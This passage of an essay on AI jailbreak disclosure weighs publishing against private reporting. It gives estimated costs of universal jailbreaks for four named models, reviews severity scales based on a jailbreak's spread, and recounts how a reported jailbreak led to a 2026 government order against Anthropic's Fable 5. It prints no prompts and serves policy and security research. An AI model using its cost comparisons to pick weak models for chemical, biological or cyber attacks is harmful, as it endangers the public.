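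Publishing jailbreaks also makes research possible. Shen, Piet, Gasmi and their respective colleagues all built their collections from prompts that people had posted openly. If everybody reported jailbreaks privately, the world would be safer in some ways, but outsiders would find jailbreaks much harder to study, and the public would have to rely on vendors' own accounts of how safe their models are.

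### How much secrecy protects

Keeping one jailbreak secret helps little if other jailbreaks are easy to find. If somebody else has a 1% chance each day of discovering the secret one, the chance of that happening during a 90-day wait is about 60%. Such rediscovery is plausible, since novices working alone fairly often arrived at strategies already in circulation.

The cost of finding a new jailbreak gives some idea of the risk. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks:

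| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below about $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | Under $300 |

Breaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24. When a model is this cheap to break, hiding one jailbreak protects almost nobody because an attacker can produce another, so the vendor needs to strengthen the whole system. When breaking a model costs thousands of dollars, a single jailbreak is worth keeping secret until the vendor has fixed the flaw.

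Publishing a jailbreak is easier to justify after the vendor has fixed it. When a company fixes a flaw in ordinary software, publishing the details endangers customers who haven't yet installed the new version. Customers don't have to install anything when a vendor patches a model on its own computers, so publication is much less risky. The remaining danger is that the jailbreak may also work on other vendors' models or on downloaded copies.

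A researcher can also publish the idea without the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the problem or a reasonable time has passed. If only one reader in 20 could turn the description into a working prompt, the *R* of 1.2 in the running example would fall to 0.06. This protection would end as soon as one of those readers posted the prompt.

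Anthropic has moved towards this approach for cyberattacks. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened a channel that pays nothing but requires no confidentiality agreement. People who report a jailbreak there can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's existing process, though it still depends on companies choosing to respond.

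### Scoring a jailbreak by how far it has spread

Two proposals would include a jailbreak's spread in the official measure of its severity. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that the US government consider "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. The scale runs from jailbreaks limited to a single sophisticated team to prompts that anyone can read, and publishing a technique ranks as less serious than publishing the prompt itself.

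Anthropic's draft scale has a similar score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. This is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, since a secret prompt can hurt fewer people.

The scoring could also encourage researchers who want quick action to publish jailbreaks instead of reporting them privately. Suppose two researchers find equally powerful jailbreaks, and one posts hers on X while the other reports his privately. Because the scores are added together, his may fall into a lower category, and a busy vendor would fix hers first. The draft lets Anthropic raise a rating above the calculated level, which could correct the problem, but a fixed deadline for private reports would be more dependable.

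### Did a shared jailbreak lead to the withdrawal of Fable 5?

A jailbreak contributed to the US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026, but probably not one that had spread online. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found it while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. The export order arrived the next afternoon.

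The administration and Anthropic disagree about the hours in between. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and provided no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

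The security company 0DIN offers a competing explanation that does involve a cascade, attributing the order to a "viral jailbreak" that Pliny had published days earlier. Pliny's claim did attract attention, but accounts from people involved suggest that Amazon's report prompted the order, and 0DIN offers a scanning tool to companies worried about such attacks. The jailbreak may not have been the only cause, since Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

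Axios also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. It isn't known what they said. If each had found a jailbreak independently, the government had much stronger grounds for alarm than Anthropic's statement suggests. If they had all heard about Amazon's, officials received at least six calls about one finding, and the repetition may have made that finding seem better established than it was.

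Amazon disclosed the finding privately to the vendor first, as the usual practice recommends, but this didn't prevent the confusion because there was no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was before the government acted on it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped establish coordinated disclosure, later read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders ordinarily ask. CNAS recommends a standing government process to reproduce a reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before officials decide how to respond. With Fable 5, that test would have addressed the central dispute, because Anthropic maintained from the first day that other public models could find the same flaws.
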